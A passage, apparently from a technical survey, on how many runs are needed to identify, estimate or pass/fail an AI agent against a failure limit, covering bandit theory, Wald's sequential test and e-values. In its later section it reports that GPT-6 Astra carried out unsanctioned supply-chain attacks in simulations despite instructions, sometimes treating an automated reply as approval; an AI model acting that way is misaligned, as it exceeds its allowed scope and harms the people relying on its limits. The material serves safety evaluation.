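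The algorithm for this setting, Navigate and Stop, also had a guarantee only as δ approaches zero, until *Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* provided the first guarantee for a fixed δ, assuming that rewards are not random. The number of samples depends on the characteristic time, the curvature of the optimisation problem that defines it, and how well connected the states are. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers a computationally efficient alternative, but its guarantee is still asymptotic and leaves out any explicit dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps. That omission could matter a great deal in a release test with δ = 5%.

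All these results concern the average reward, and a developer may care more about rare disasters. Essakine and Vernade study a score that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the total reward of an episode, E is the average over episodes, and a negative β penalises bad episodes more heavily. They prove that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly best policy grows as e^(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward that an episode can yield, and they give an algorithm that nearly achieves this. The best previous guarantee grew as e^(2|β|H). With β = −1 and both G and H equal to 10, the exponential factor falls from about 485 million to about 22,000. It can't fall much further, because in the hardest environments a failure is too rare to show up in a small sample and yet bad enough to change the score.

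### Evaluating many policies with the same data

A developer with a list of policies can also save samples by using each sample to evaluate several policies. Theorists call this uniform off-policy evaluation when a single data set is used to estimate every policy's value accurately. If all the estimates are within ε/2 of the true values, the policy with the best estimate is within ε of the true best. One way to get these estimates is to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the data and then calculate every policy's value from them.

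*Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis, 2024) introduces CAESAR, an algorithm that chooses which data to collect. It first estimates how often each policy reaches each state and action. These estimates only have to be within 25% of the true value for all but the rarest combinations, so the number of samples this phase needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². CAESAR then looks for a mixture of policies that covers the states and actions the candidates reach, collects runs from that mixture and reweights them for each candidate. It weights individual state-action pairs instead of whole runs, so it avoids the curse of horizon.

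The number of runs, apart from logarithmic and smaller terms, is

(H⁴/ε²) Σ_h max_k Σ_(s,a) d_h^k(s,a)² / μ_h(s,a),

where d_h^k(s,a) is the probability that policy k is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s,a) is the same probability for the data. If all K policies behave alike, the inner sum is 1 at every step. If they never overlap, it can rise to K.

The powers of H limit the practical value of this guarantee. Even for identical policies, the bound is of order H⁵/ε², while running each of the K policies separately takes about KH²/ε² samples. For H = 20 steps, CAESAR's guarantee is better only when there are more than about 8,000 candidates. The algorithm may do better in practice than its bound, but a developer choosing among ten prompts has little reason to use it.

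### When only the difference matters

Identifying the best candidate sometimes takes fewer samples than estimating the failure rate of even one. Suppose two prompts differ in one paragraph about protected branches. The old prompt fails on 10% of tasks and the new one on 9%. The developer runs both on the same tasks, and the results agree on 98% of them. Only the old prompt fails on 1.5% of the tasks, and only the new one fails on 0.5%.

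The difference between the two prompts' results on the same task has a variance of about 0.02. If each prompt had its own random tasks, the variances would add up to about 0.17. By the normal approximation, about 760 shared tasks, or 1,530 runs, are enough to estimate the difference to within 1 point. The better prompt will then come out ahead about 97.5% of the time. Separate tasks would take 13,200 runs. Estimating just the old prompt's failure rate to within 1 point would take about 3,460 runs.

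This works because both prompts fail on the same tasks. If failures were random, with a 10% chance on every task, running both prompts on the same tasks would save nothing. Language models usually generate their output partly at random, so the real saving will fall between these two cases, and a pilot test can measure it.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) found in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that learning only the differences between policies is enough to find a good policy in contextual bandits, where the agent meets a random situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Running both prompts on random tasks fits this description if a whole run counts as one action. In MDPs with several steps, learning only the differences is not quite enough.

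Their counterexample has two policies that take the same first action and differ only in two states, which they reach with a probability of at most 3ε. One policy does better in the first of these states and the other in the second. A tester can reach both states often by taking a different first action, and so learn the rewards there from few samples. But which policy is better overall also depends on how often the shared first action leads to each state. Learning this takes at least (1/ε) ln(1/(2.4δ)) samples, or about 210 for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. Estimating each policy separately would take on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000. A developer who writes special tasks to test the changed paragraph may likewise learn that the new prompt helps in one kind of repository and does harm in another, but not how common each kind is.

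Narang and colleagues' algorithm therefore learns how one reference policy behaves and then estimates how every other policy differs from it. Its guarantee applies to MDPs with finitely many states and actions and to a finite list of policies. The guarantee includes an extra term that grows as 1/ε^(5/3), multiplied by an unspecified polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. At ε = 1%, 1/ε² is only 4.6 times as large as 1/ε^(5/3), so the polynomial could easily make the extra term dominate. The paired test of two prompts is simpler and has a clearer benefit.

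### Identify or estimate?

When a developer picks the prompt with the lowest observed failure rate, that rate will tend to be lower than the prompt's true rate, because the prompt was probably lucky. If ten prompts all have a true failure rate of 1% and the developer runs each 1,000 times, the one with the fewest failures will have about 5.5 on average, an observed rate of 0.55%. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer needs to run the chosen prompt again and count only the new runs.

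Whether it takes more runs to identify the best candidate or to estimate one depends on the number of candidates, the gap between them and the accuracy demanded of the estimate. By the uniform Hoeffding counts, identification is cheaper if

Δ > 2ε √(K ln(2K/δ) / ln(2/δ)).

With ten candidates and δ = 5%, choosing among them takes fewer runs than estimating one failure rate only if the gap between candidates is at least about eight times the estimate's margin of error. Choosing among ten prompts that are 5 points apart takes 48,000 runs. That is fewer than the 73,800 needed to estimate one failure rate to within half a point, but more than the 18,400 needed to estimate it to within one point. With only two candidates, a gap of about three times the margin is enough. If the two tend to fail on the same tasks, choosing between them with paired runs can take fewer runs than estimation even when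 the gap is no larger than the margin.

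## Can one know how good the best policy is before finding it?

Before searching for a better policy, a developer may want to know whether the search can succeed. If the best policy available fails on 3% of tasks, searching longer will not produce one that meets a 1% limit. Theorists call the value of that best policy the optimal value, V*, and some have asked whether a tester can estimate it from fewer samples than it takes to find the policy.

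For a list of separate candidates, the answer is no. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) shows that estimating the best average score among K candidates to within ε takes on the order of K/ε² samples in the worst case, as does finding a nearly best candidate. For example, one of ten prompts might score ε above the other nine, which are all equal. If the developer has hardly run one of the nine, then as far as the developer can tell, that prompt could score 4ε above the other eight, which would make V* 3ε higher. The developer has to run each prompt often enough to rule this out.

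Fewer runs may be enough when tasks have measurable features. Suppose the developer wants a router, a program that picks a prompt for each task, instead of a single prompt for all tasks. The router describes each task by d numbers, such as the size of the repository or how often certain words occur in the request. If each prompt's expected score is a weighted sum of these numbers, finding a good router means learning the weights, but estimating how well the best router would do can take far fewer runs.

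### A vector and its length

A tester wants to estimate an unknown vector β of d numbers. Each sample is a noisy copy, Z = β + g, where the entries of g are independent normal errors with variance 1. The tester averages n samples. Each entry of the average is off by about 1/√n, so the squared errors over all d entries add up to about d/n. With d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the total is about 10. If β has length 1, the average has a squared length of about 11, of which only 1 comes from β. It takes a million samples to reduce the total squared error to about 0.01, which puts the estimate within about 0.1 of β.

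Now suppose the tester wants only the squared length, ‖β‖². Multiplying two different samples entry by entry and adding up the products gives

Z₁·Z₂ = ‖β‖² + β·g₁ + β·g₂ + g₁·g₂.

The last three terms average to zero because the errors are independent, so the product is an unbiased estimate of ‖β‖². (Multiplying a sample by itself wouldn't work, because g₁·g₁ averages d.) One product is almost useless, since g₁·g₂ has a standard deviation of √d, or 100. But n samples form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the g·g terms of different pairs are uncorrelated. The average over all pairs has a variance of

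4‖β‖²/n + 2d/(n(n − 1)).

Because the number of pairs grows as n², the second term becomes small once n is well above √d. With d = 10,000, about 1,630 samples are enough to estimate the squared length with a standard error of 0.1. With d = 1,000,000, about 14,300 samples are enough, while learning β to within 0.1 would take 100 million. The tester still doesn't know the vector's direction, because with d = 10,000, about 86% of the squared length of the average of the 1,630 samples is noise.

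A run of an agent gives one score y for a task with known features x, rather than a noisy copy of a whole vector. But if the features have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, multiplying the score by each feature gives a vector whose average is β, which can take the place of Z. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, used this approach to estimate how much of the variation in scores the best linear function of the features could explain. For a fixed confidence, the error is of order √(d + n)/n, so on the order of √d runs are enough for a fixed accuracy. This holds even if the scores are not a linear function of the features. No method can make this estimate with fewer than order √d runs, because with so few it cannot reliably distinguish scores that are pure noise from scores that are almost entirely predictable. Learning the weights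 takes on the order of d runs even when the scores contain no noise, much as solving for d unknowns takes d equations.

The √d count depends on knowing the covariance of the features, that is, how they vary together. Without it, much of the signal could lie in a combination of features that hardly varies. In Kong and Valiant's results, estimating to within an error of order ε then takes d^(1−√ε) runs, times a factor that depends on ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, d^(1−√ε) is about 4,000, while √d is 100. If there is also no limit on how large the weights can be, the tester needs order d runs again. However, the covariance depends only on the tasks, so the developer can estimate it from the features of some multiple of d task descriptions without running the agent.

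### The value of the best router

Kong, Brunskill and Valiant (2020), in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits*, applied this idea to choosing actions. They studied a disjoint linear contextual bandit, where each of the K actions has its own weight vector, unrelated to the others. The features follow a normal distribution with a known covariance.

Consider two prompts with the same average score. The larger of any two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, so the best router beats either prompt by half the average size of the difference between their expected scores. That difference is (β₁ − β₂)·x. It follows a normal distribution because x does, and if the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, its standard deviation is the length of β₁ − β₂. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the router's gain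 is

‖β₁ − β₂‖/√(2π),

or about 0.4 times the length. The router itself would need the direction of β₁ − β₂ to choose between the prompts, but its value depends only on the length. With K prompts, the expected scores follow a K-dimensional normal distribution. The tester can estimate its variances and covariances from products of different runs, and then calculate the average of the largest score.

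This takes on the order of K√d/ε² runs in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Kong and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. For two prompts, 10,000 features and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 5,000 runs, whereas learning a good router takes d/ε², or 250,000. The formula divides by ε² because the products estimate a squared length. If the two prompts are identical, the true length is zero, so an error of 0.04 in the squared length becomes an error of 0.2 in the length.

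The guarantee in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* applies only when ε is at least √(ln K)/d^(1/4). With 10,000 features, that minimum is about 0.08 for two prompts and 0.15 for ten, on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of about 1. If an agent fails on 1% of its tasks, its yes/no results have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so 0.15 on the theory's scale corresponds to roughly 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole limit. Kong and Valiant have a version of their method for yes/no results, but it works only when the two results are equally common, and in a safety test failures are usually much rarer than clean runs.

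### When the features are not normal

Counts of files or words do not follow a normal distribution, and Lee and colleagues show that the saving can disappear in a more general setting. Their example has only two actions, and the tester doesn't know the covariance of the features. In one version the features completely determine the scores, and in the other the scores are pure noise. After d/16 rounds, no algorithm can reliably tell the two versions apart, even if it sees the scores of both actions in every round. Estimating V* to within some fixed error therefore takes order d samples.

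The √d rate is again achievable under stronger assumptions. The tester must know the covariances and higher moments of the features, such as the average product of three or four of them. The tester could estimate these moments from a large collection of task descriptions. The features must also vary enough in every direction without producing extreme values too often, and all expected scores must lie between −1 and 1.

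The method replaces the maximum with a polynomial. For two prompts, the maximum is the average of their expected scores plus |u|/2, where u is the difference between those scores. The difficult part is |u|, but u² + 1/8 is within 1/8 of it when u lies between −1 and 1. The average of u² is a squared length, which can be estimated from products of pairs of runs, so this gives V* to within 1/16. A more accurate answer needs higher powers of u, which require products of more runs. Because |u| has a kink at zero, the polynomial's degree has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and its coefficients grow exponentially with the degree.

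For a fixed number of actions, the resulting number of samples is roughly

2^(C/ε) √d/ε⁵,

where C depends on the number of actions. (The full bound has another factor that also grows as ε shrinks.) Even if C were only 1, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 would multiply this by more than 30,000. Lee and colleagues suspect that nobody can avoid the exponential factor in general, but they have no proof. For coarse estimates the method does better than this formula suggests. In a simulation with two actions and 300 features, a degree-two version had a much smaller error than methods that first fit the weights by regression, using at most 100 samples.

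### An upper bound that takes fewer samples

To avoid the exponential growth, Lee and colleagues also estimate an upper bound on V*. They replace the actions' expected scores with normal variables whose pairwise differences have the same variances, and let U be the average value of the variables' maximum. The tester splits the runs in half, estimates the weights from each half, and multiplies the two estimates to get the variances of the differences. This takes on the order of √d/ε² samples and doesn't require the higher moments.

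If the features are normal, U equals V*. Otherwise V* is at most a constant times U, and U can exceed V* by at most a factor of order √(log K). A developer who wants to rule out a whole class of policies can use an upper bound like this. But the theorem doesn't give the constant, so when the features aren't normal, the developer can't yet turn U into a failure rate to compare with the limit.

One application is testing whether it is worth adding expensive actions to cheap ones, such as letting a router send tasks to a human reviewer. In this setting all actions share one vector of weights and differ only in their features, so a developer can learn whether the expensive actions would add anything by running only the cheap ones. Given enough task descriptions, the test can detect an improvement Δ from about √d/Δ² runs, while a test based on ordinary regression needs about d/Δ². In simulations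 with 600 features, it detected a true improvement of 0.133 more often than the regression test did. The journal version, *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in Linear Contextual Bandits Beyond Gaussianity* (2024), adds promising results from a simulation based on historical dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin.

This example makes the strong assumption that a human reviewer's results follow the same weights as the prompts' results. If they don't, the prompt runs can't be used to predict the reviewer's results, however many there are.

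### Knowing that a better policy exists

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) considers a choice between two treatments for k types of people. The treatments can stand for an old and a new prompt, and the types of people for k kinds of task. All kinds are equally common, and the scores for each follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The tester runs each prompt n times on each kind, for 2kn runs in all.

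The optimal policy problem is to pick the better prompt for every kind. In the improving policy problem, the algorithm may assign prompts to only some kinds, but the result must beat using one prompt everywhere, no matter which prompt handles the remaining kinds. The policy existence problem is only to decide whether such an improvement is possible, which it is if the new prompt is better on at least one kind and worse on at least one other.

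An algorithm may also abstain. If it had to answer, it could output an improving policy by luck after a few runs, without evidence that the policy was an improvement, and finding one could look easier than knowing that one exists. Bastani and colleagues call an algorithm valid if, whatever the truth is, it gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ. Its sample complexity is the smallest n at which it also abstains with probability at most δ.

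Finding an improving policy shows that one exists, so deciding whether one exists never takes more samples than finding one. Finding an improving policy, in turn, never takes more samples than finding the optimal policy, because the optimal policy is an improving policy if it uses both prompts, and if it uses only one, no improvement exists.

Finding the optimal policy can be strictly harder than finding an improving one. Suppose the two prompts are equally good on one kind of task. A valid algorithm has to choose correctly if the new prompt is very slightly better there and also if it is very slightly worse, so on a tie it will usually keep abstaining however many runs it gets. An improving policy can leave that kind out. If at least one kind favours each prompt by τ or more, the sufficient number of runs per prompt and kind is

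n = 8σ² ln(2k/δ)/τ²,

where σ² is the largest sum of the two prompts' variances on any kind. With 100 kinds, failure rates of around 10%, τ = 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, that is about 1,200 runs per prompt and kind, or 240,000 in all.

The general bound for deciding whether a good policy exists is almost the same as the bound for finding one, so it doesn't show that deciding is easier. But a test for existence can pool weak evidence from many kinds. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds and the developer runs the old and new prompts once on each. On 10,000 kinds the new prompt is better, and it wins a single comparison 69% of the time. On the other 90,000 it is worse by the same amount, but the results are so noisy that it still wins 49% of the comparisons. It should therefore win about 51,000. If it were better on no kind, it would win at most about 50,000, give or take 160, so it must be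 better on some. Yet even among the kinds with its most impressive wins, it is worse on about half. If a few other kinds clearly favour the old prompt, the developer knows that a mixture would beat either prompt alone, but not which mixture.

Bastani and colleagues prove a version of this for monotone algorithms. An algorithm is monotone if, whenever it assigns the new prompt to one kind, it also assigns it to every kind whose estimated advantage, divided by its standard deviation, is at least as large. They construct an example in which n = 1 is enough to decide whether an improving policy exists once k is large enough, but a monotone algorithm needs n to grow as a small power of k to find one. That power is below 1/16, so the growth factor is less than 2.4 even with a million kinds, where n = 1 already requires two million runs.

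There are two reasons to consider this separation only partial. One is that the proof as written has a gap. It groups each kind that the new prompt improves with many that it harms, and relies on some harmed kind in each group probably looking better than the improved one. It calculates that probability by multiplying the chances of the individual comparisons as if they were independent, but they all involve the same improved kind. In a group of 100 kinds with identically distributed results, any given kind has a 1% chance of looking best, whereas multiplying 99 chances of one half gives practically zero. The theorem may still be true for an enormous number of kinds, because there would be enough harmed kinds to fill the top ranks.

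The result also depends on monotonicity. In the example, the improved kinds all share one standard deviation, the harmed kinds have different ones, and the algorithm knows them all. A non-monotone algorithm could average the results over all kinds with the same standard deviation, find that one group has a positive average, and assign the new prompt to that whole group. With enough kinds, n = 1 would be sufficient for this too. So it remains open whether, with no restriction on the algorithm, deciding whether an improving policy exists can take fewer samples than finding one.

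### Ruling out a class of policies

No policy in a class can have a higher value than V*. If the developer can show that V* is below 99%, every router that chooses among these prompts using these features will exceed the 1% limit, including one already in use. The developer can then stop looking for a better router and write new prompts or measure other features. This assumes that the scores are linear in the features. If they aren't, a router that uses the features in some other way might do better.

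If V* is 99.5%, some router in the class would pass, but the estimate doesn't show which one, and the developer's current router could still fail on 5% of tasks. A router built from the same few runs would probably choose badly, because those runs contain little information about the direction of the weights. Knowing only that some policy is an improvement is even less useful, since that policy's failure rate may also be over the limit. To release a particular router, the developer has to test it on separate runs.

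## Does a pass or fail decision need fewer samples than an estimate?

A release test of the coding agent can only end in a pass or a fail, so the tester can stop sampling as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. The number of samples this takes depends mainly on how far the agent's failure rate p is from the limit p0.

### The fewest runs that could settle it

Garivier and Kaufmann's lower limit for identification has a simpler counterpart for a single agent. Take one agent with p = 0.1% and another whose rate is just over the 1% limit. A test with error probability δ has to pass the first with probability at least 1 − δ and the second with probability at most δ. Each run of the first agent gives, on average, kl(p, p0) of evidence that its rate is not 1%. If the tester uses N runs, the expected total is kl(p, p0) times the average of N. The verdict is only a summary of those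 runs, and a summary can't contain more evidence than the runs did. The total therefore has to be at least the divergence between the two agents' verdicts, which gives

E[N] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) / kl(p, p0).

For δ = 5%, the numerator is again 2.65. For p = 0.1%, the denominator is 0.001 × ln(0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.0067, so no test can manage with fewer than about 390 runs on average. The same formula applies to agents over the limit:

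| True failure rate | Fewest runs on average, for a limit of 1% and δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 390 |
| 0.5% | 1,700 |
| 0.9% | 51,000 |
| 1.1% | 54,000 |
| 2% | 680 |
| 5% | 64 |
| 29.2% | 4 |

When p is close to the limit p0, kl(p, p0) is approximately (p − p0)² / (2p0(1 − p0)), so halving the gap between p and p0 roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Tirinzoni and Degenne (2022), in *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification*, give a version of this bound that covers any question with a finite list of possible answers. Its numerator is ln(1/(2.4δ)), or 2.12 for δ = 5%, so for a single agent it is slightly weaker and requires about 315 runs instead of 390.

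### Wald's sequential test

A tester can come close to this minimum with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. It compares two exact rates. Here these are 1%, at which the agent should fail, and 0.1%, at which it should pass. With both errors at 5%, the test works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After a clean run, add ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, because a clean run is slightly more probable at 0.1% than at 1%.
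3. After a failure, subtract ln(10), or about 2.3, because a failure is ten times as probable at 1%.
4. Pass the agent if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Fail it if the total falls to −2.94. Otherwise run the agent again.

An agent that never fails a run passes the test after 326 runs. Each failure offsets about 254 clean runs, so an agent with one failure passes after 581 runs. An agent fails the test if its second failure comes within the first 185 runs.

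The boundary of 2.94 means that any record that leads to a pass is at least 19 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%. The total chance of a pass is therefore also at least 19 times as high at 0.1% as at 1%, so the probability of a false pass can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%. The same reasoning limits false fails, and the two error probabilities can't add up to more than 10%. In this example, the probability of a false pass is about 5.1% and that of a false fail is about 2%. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit can raise the upper boundary to ln(20), which adds only six clean runs.

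When p = 0.1%, Wald's test takes about 410 runs on average, about a third fewer than a fixed test with similar error rates. The fixed test takes about 630 runs and passes the agent if it fails at most twice. Allowing only one failure would take fewer runs but would wrongly fail about 8% of agents with p = 0.1%. Similarly, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that Wald's test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when a model lacks the capability. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support their claims.

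Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with errors as small needs fewer runs on average at either of the two rates. This is because the running total contains all the information from past runs about which rate is the true one. Whether it is worth continuing therefore depends only on the total, whatever order of clean runs and failures produced it, so the best plan is to stop once the total leaves a certain range. A single test can still take longer than the fixed-length test, so testers often set a maximum number of runs in advance.

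Most agents will have neither of the two rates. The range between them is called the indifference region because the tester accepts either verdict there. An agent at 0.5% is within the limit, but it passes this test only about 38% of the time. The test reaches a verdict on it after about 480 runs on average, but a reliable verdict would take at least 1,700. The tester therefore uses fewer runs but wrongly fails many moderately safe agents. A developer who expects a rate of about 0.5% should ask for a narrower region before the test begins and pay for the extra runs.

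The literature on bandits often puts this region on both sides of the limit. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) don't count a wrong decision as an error if the true average is within ε of the limit. That is reasonable for their example of deciding which machines are worth keeping, but in a safety test it would mean that passing an agent slightly over the limit doesn't count as an error. The region should lie entirely below the limit, as it does here.

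### A fair comparison with estimation

Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 runs, compared with 630 for the fixed test and 410 for Wald's. Most of the difference arises because that estimate is much more precise than the decision requires. Telling 0.1% from 1% only requires estimating the rate to within half the gap, or 0.45 points. This takes about 1,900 runs by the variance formula, if the estimate must be that precise for any rate up to 1%. That is three times as many runs as the fixed test needs, partly because a 95% estimate allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

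At 0.9% the difference is smaller still. A fixed test that distinguishes 0.9% from 1% takes about 102,000 runs, and an estimate to within half that gap takes about 150,000. Both numbers grow with the inverse square of the gap, so testing has no general advantage over an estimate just precise enough to decide. A test needs fewer runs when the gap is wide and nobody needs to know the rate more precisely than the decision requires, or when the tester can stop early.

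A decision can also take more runs than a useful estimate. About 8,600 runs would show that an agent fails on 0.9% of its tasks, give or take 0.2 percentage points. That might be precise enough for an insurer, but a tester would need at least 51,000 runs on average to decide reliably whether the agent's failure rate is under 1%.

### Failing is often quick

A model far above the limit can fail after only a few runs, as the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) counts of simulated attacks on software suppliers show. If the limit had been 1% and each model's true attack rate matched its observed rate, Wald's test would fail GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 29.2%, at its second attack. That would take about seven runs on average, compared with about 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would attack two or more times in seven runs only about 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 would have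 needed 326 runs without an attack to pass.

The verdict would apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment and that AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still attacked "occasionally" when AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly which parts of the environment were in scope, but it gives no rate. If the rate was lower under those instructions, reaching a verdict could take far more samples.

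The number of runs needed also depends on what the judge counts as an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A lenient judge might not count some of those attacks. If a judge excused nine out of ten attacks, the remaining 2.9% would still exceed a 1% limit, but a reliable verdict would take at least about 220 runs instead of four.

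Dangerous abilities can be established just as quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the limit had been success in 10% of attempts, the first two would have been enough to fail the model, since a model at that limit succeeds twice in a row only 1% of the time. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that rate, the 630 runs that might pass a safe model under a 1% limit would cost about $106,000 and take more than a year if run one after another. Wald's test would save roughly $37,000 on average.

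Tests of expensive agents are usually much smaller. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks for a total of 122 runs, an average of about 17 per model. A model that fails 29% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 17 runs. But a model exactly at a 1% limit would have an 84% chance of no failures, so 17 clean runs would be very weak evidence for passing a model.

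### Looking at the results early

A fixed test loses its guarantee if the tester checks the results during the test and stops when they are favourable. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of having no failures in 299 runs. The same limit applies to one or fewer failures in 473 runs, and to two or fewer in 628. Each test is valid if the tester chooses it beforehand. But if the tester checks at all three points and passes the agent at the first favourable result, the chance of a false pass rises to about 9%, and with unlimited checks the agent would eventually pass.

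Wald's test allows a check after every run, but it still requires the tester to choose two rates in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee whenever the tester stops, even if the reason is that the money ran out. One way to construct such a test is to treat it as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the agent is at or over the limit. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1, and after each run multiplies it by

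1 + b(p0 − X),

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean run. The tester can choose a new b between 0 and 1/(1 − p0) before every run. If p is at least p0, the average of this factor is 1 + b(p0 − p), which is at most 1. The capital can grow by luck, but not on average.

Statisticians call the capital an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the capital has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise a tester who stopped betting at 20 would have more than 1 on average. If the tester passes the agent when the capital reaches 20, the probability of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the capital. The tester can use a second series of bets in the opposite direction to fail the agent.

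With b = 0.909, a clean run multiplies the capital by 1.009 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. Wald's test uses the same factors to compare a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the capital takes about 445 runs on average to reach 20, slightly more than the 410 that Wald's test takes. The extra runs go mainly to safe agents that happen to have failures early, which Wald's test would fail but whose capital can still recover here.

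Not knowing the true rate adds even more runs. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester who bets as if it were 0.1% will lose nearly all the capital, although the agent is within the limit. A more cautious tester can split the initial capital equally among bets suited to rates of 0, 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. In the worst case, only one of the four bets makes money, and it has to multiply its share of the capital by 80. The test then takes up to about 650 runs on average at a true rate of 0.1%, which cancels the saving over the fixed test. At 0.5%, it takes up to about 2,800 runs on average. A fixed test would take about 3,100, and the tester would have to know in advance to plan for a rate of 0.5%.

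Some recent tools for stopping evaluations early are designed for estimating a score rather than making a pass or fail decision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that stops an evaluation when the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. It saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, though AISI notes that it would save less if the evaluator had planned fewer runs. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the underlying Bayesian model, which combines information across tasks and doesn't require the evaluator to know their difficulty in advance.

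Because optstop's rule doesn't refer to a limit, it can stop too late or too early for a pass or fail decision. If a model fails 29% of the time, the rule may keep sampling long after it is clear that the failure rate exceeds a 1% limit. If a model fails 0.9% of the time, the rule may stop while the interval still contains the limit. AISI recognises that the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success, so the program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but more data doesn't guarantee a particular false-pass probability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports an 80% saving on a leaderboard of vision-language models with an interval 2.5 points wide. That may be narrow enough to rank models, but it is too wide for a limit of 1%.

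### Many kinds of task

An agent with an overall failure rate under 1% can still be dangerous in one category of tasks. Suppose tasks fall into ten equally common categories, and the agent fails on 9% of database tasks and 0.05% of tasks in each other category. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.95%. An authority may therefore require the agent to meet the limit in every category.

Deciding which of several categories have average scores above a threshold is called the thresholding bandit problem. Locatelli and colleagues compare it to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, and compare best-arm identification to a contest. They measure difficulty by the sum of 1/Δ² over the categories, where Δ is a category's distance from the threshold plus any tolerance ε. Suppose one category is 1 point from the threshold and nine are 10 points away. Testing all ten as thoroughly as the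 hardest would take about nine times as many runs as the sum implies.

Their algorithm, APT, doesn't need to know the gaps. It runs each category once, then always runs the category with the smallest value of √n × (|p̂ − p0| + ε), where n is the category's number of runs so far and p̂ is its observed failure rate. Clear cases soon reach a high value, so most runs go to categories near the threshold. For a budget of T runs, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially as T grows relative to the sum, and Locatelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better, except for constants and logarithmic factors. But the constants matter in practice. For ten categories that are each 5 points from the threshold, their guarantee needs about 830,000 runs to bring the probability of a mistake down to 5%, while Hoeffding's bound shows that 10,600 runs divided equally would be enough. APT probably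 performs much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is too loose for planning a release test.

A tester can also settle categories one at a time. Tirinzoni and Degenne show that, with a stopping rule that holds at all times at once, an algorithm can discard each wrong possibility as soon as there is enough evidence against it, instead of waiting until it can discard them all. This never takes more samples and keeps the same error probability. In their experiments, it reduced computing time more than the number of samples.

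To fail the agent, the tester needs to find only one category over the threshold, but showing that none is over requires evidence on all K categories. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies how quickly one can find an average at or above a threshold. Its intended use is finding good drugs or products, but the same mathematics applies to finding categories with high failure rates. The algorithm samples the category with the highest failure rate so far, after adding a bonus for categories it has hardly tried. It reports a category once the lower confidence limit on its failure rate reaches the threshold, and drops one once the upper limit falls below it. As δ approaches zero, the number of samples needed to find the first bad category depends only on how far the worst category is over the threshold.

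If an agent fails on 29% of tasks in one of ten categories and hardly ever in the others, a tester who runs the categories in turn will see a second failure in the bad category after about 64 runs on average. A tester who stays with the first category where the agent fails will need about 33. If the agent instead fails on 0.1% of tasks in every category, a pass by Wald's test takes about 410 runs per category, or 4,100 in all. In a related problem, bad-arm existence checking, the tester only has to decide whether any category is over the limit, not which one. This doesn't reduce the runs needed for a pass, because any untested category could be the bad one.

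### One overall pass or ten separate claims

When a tester runs ten tests with a 5% error each, the overall chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, as long as the agent must pass all ten. If the agent is over the limit in the database category, for example, a false pass requires a mistake in that category's test, which has a probability of at most 5%. The other nine tests can only make a false pass less likely.

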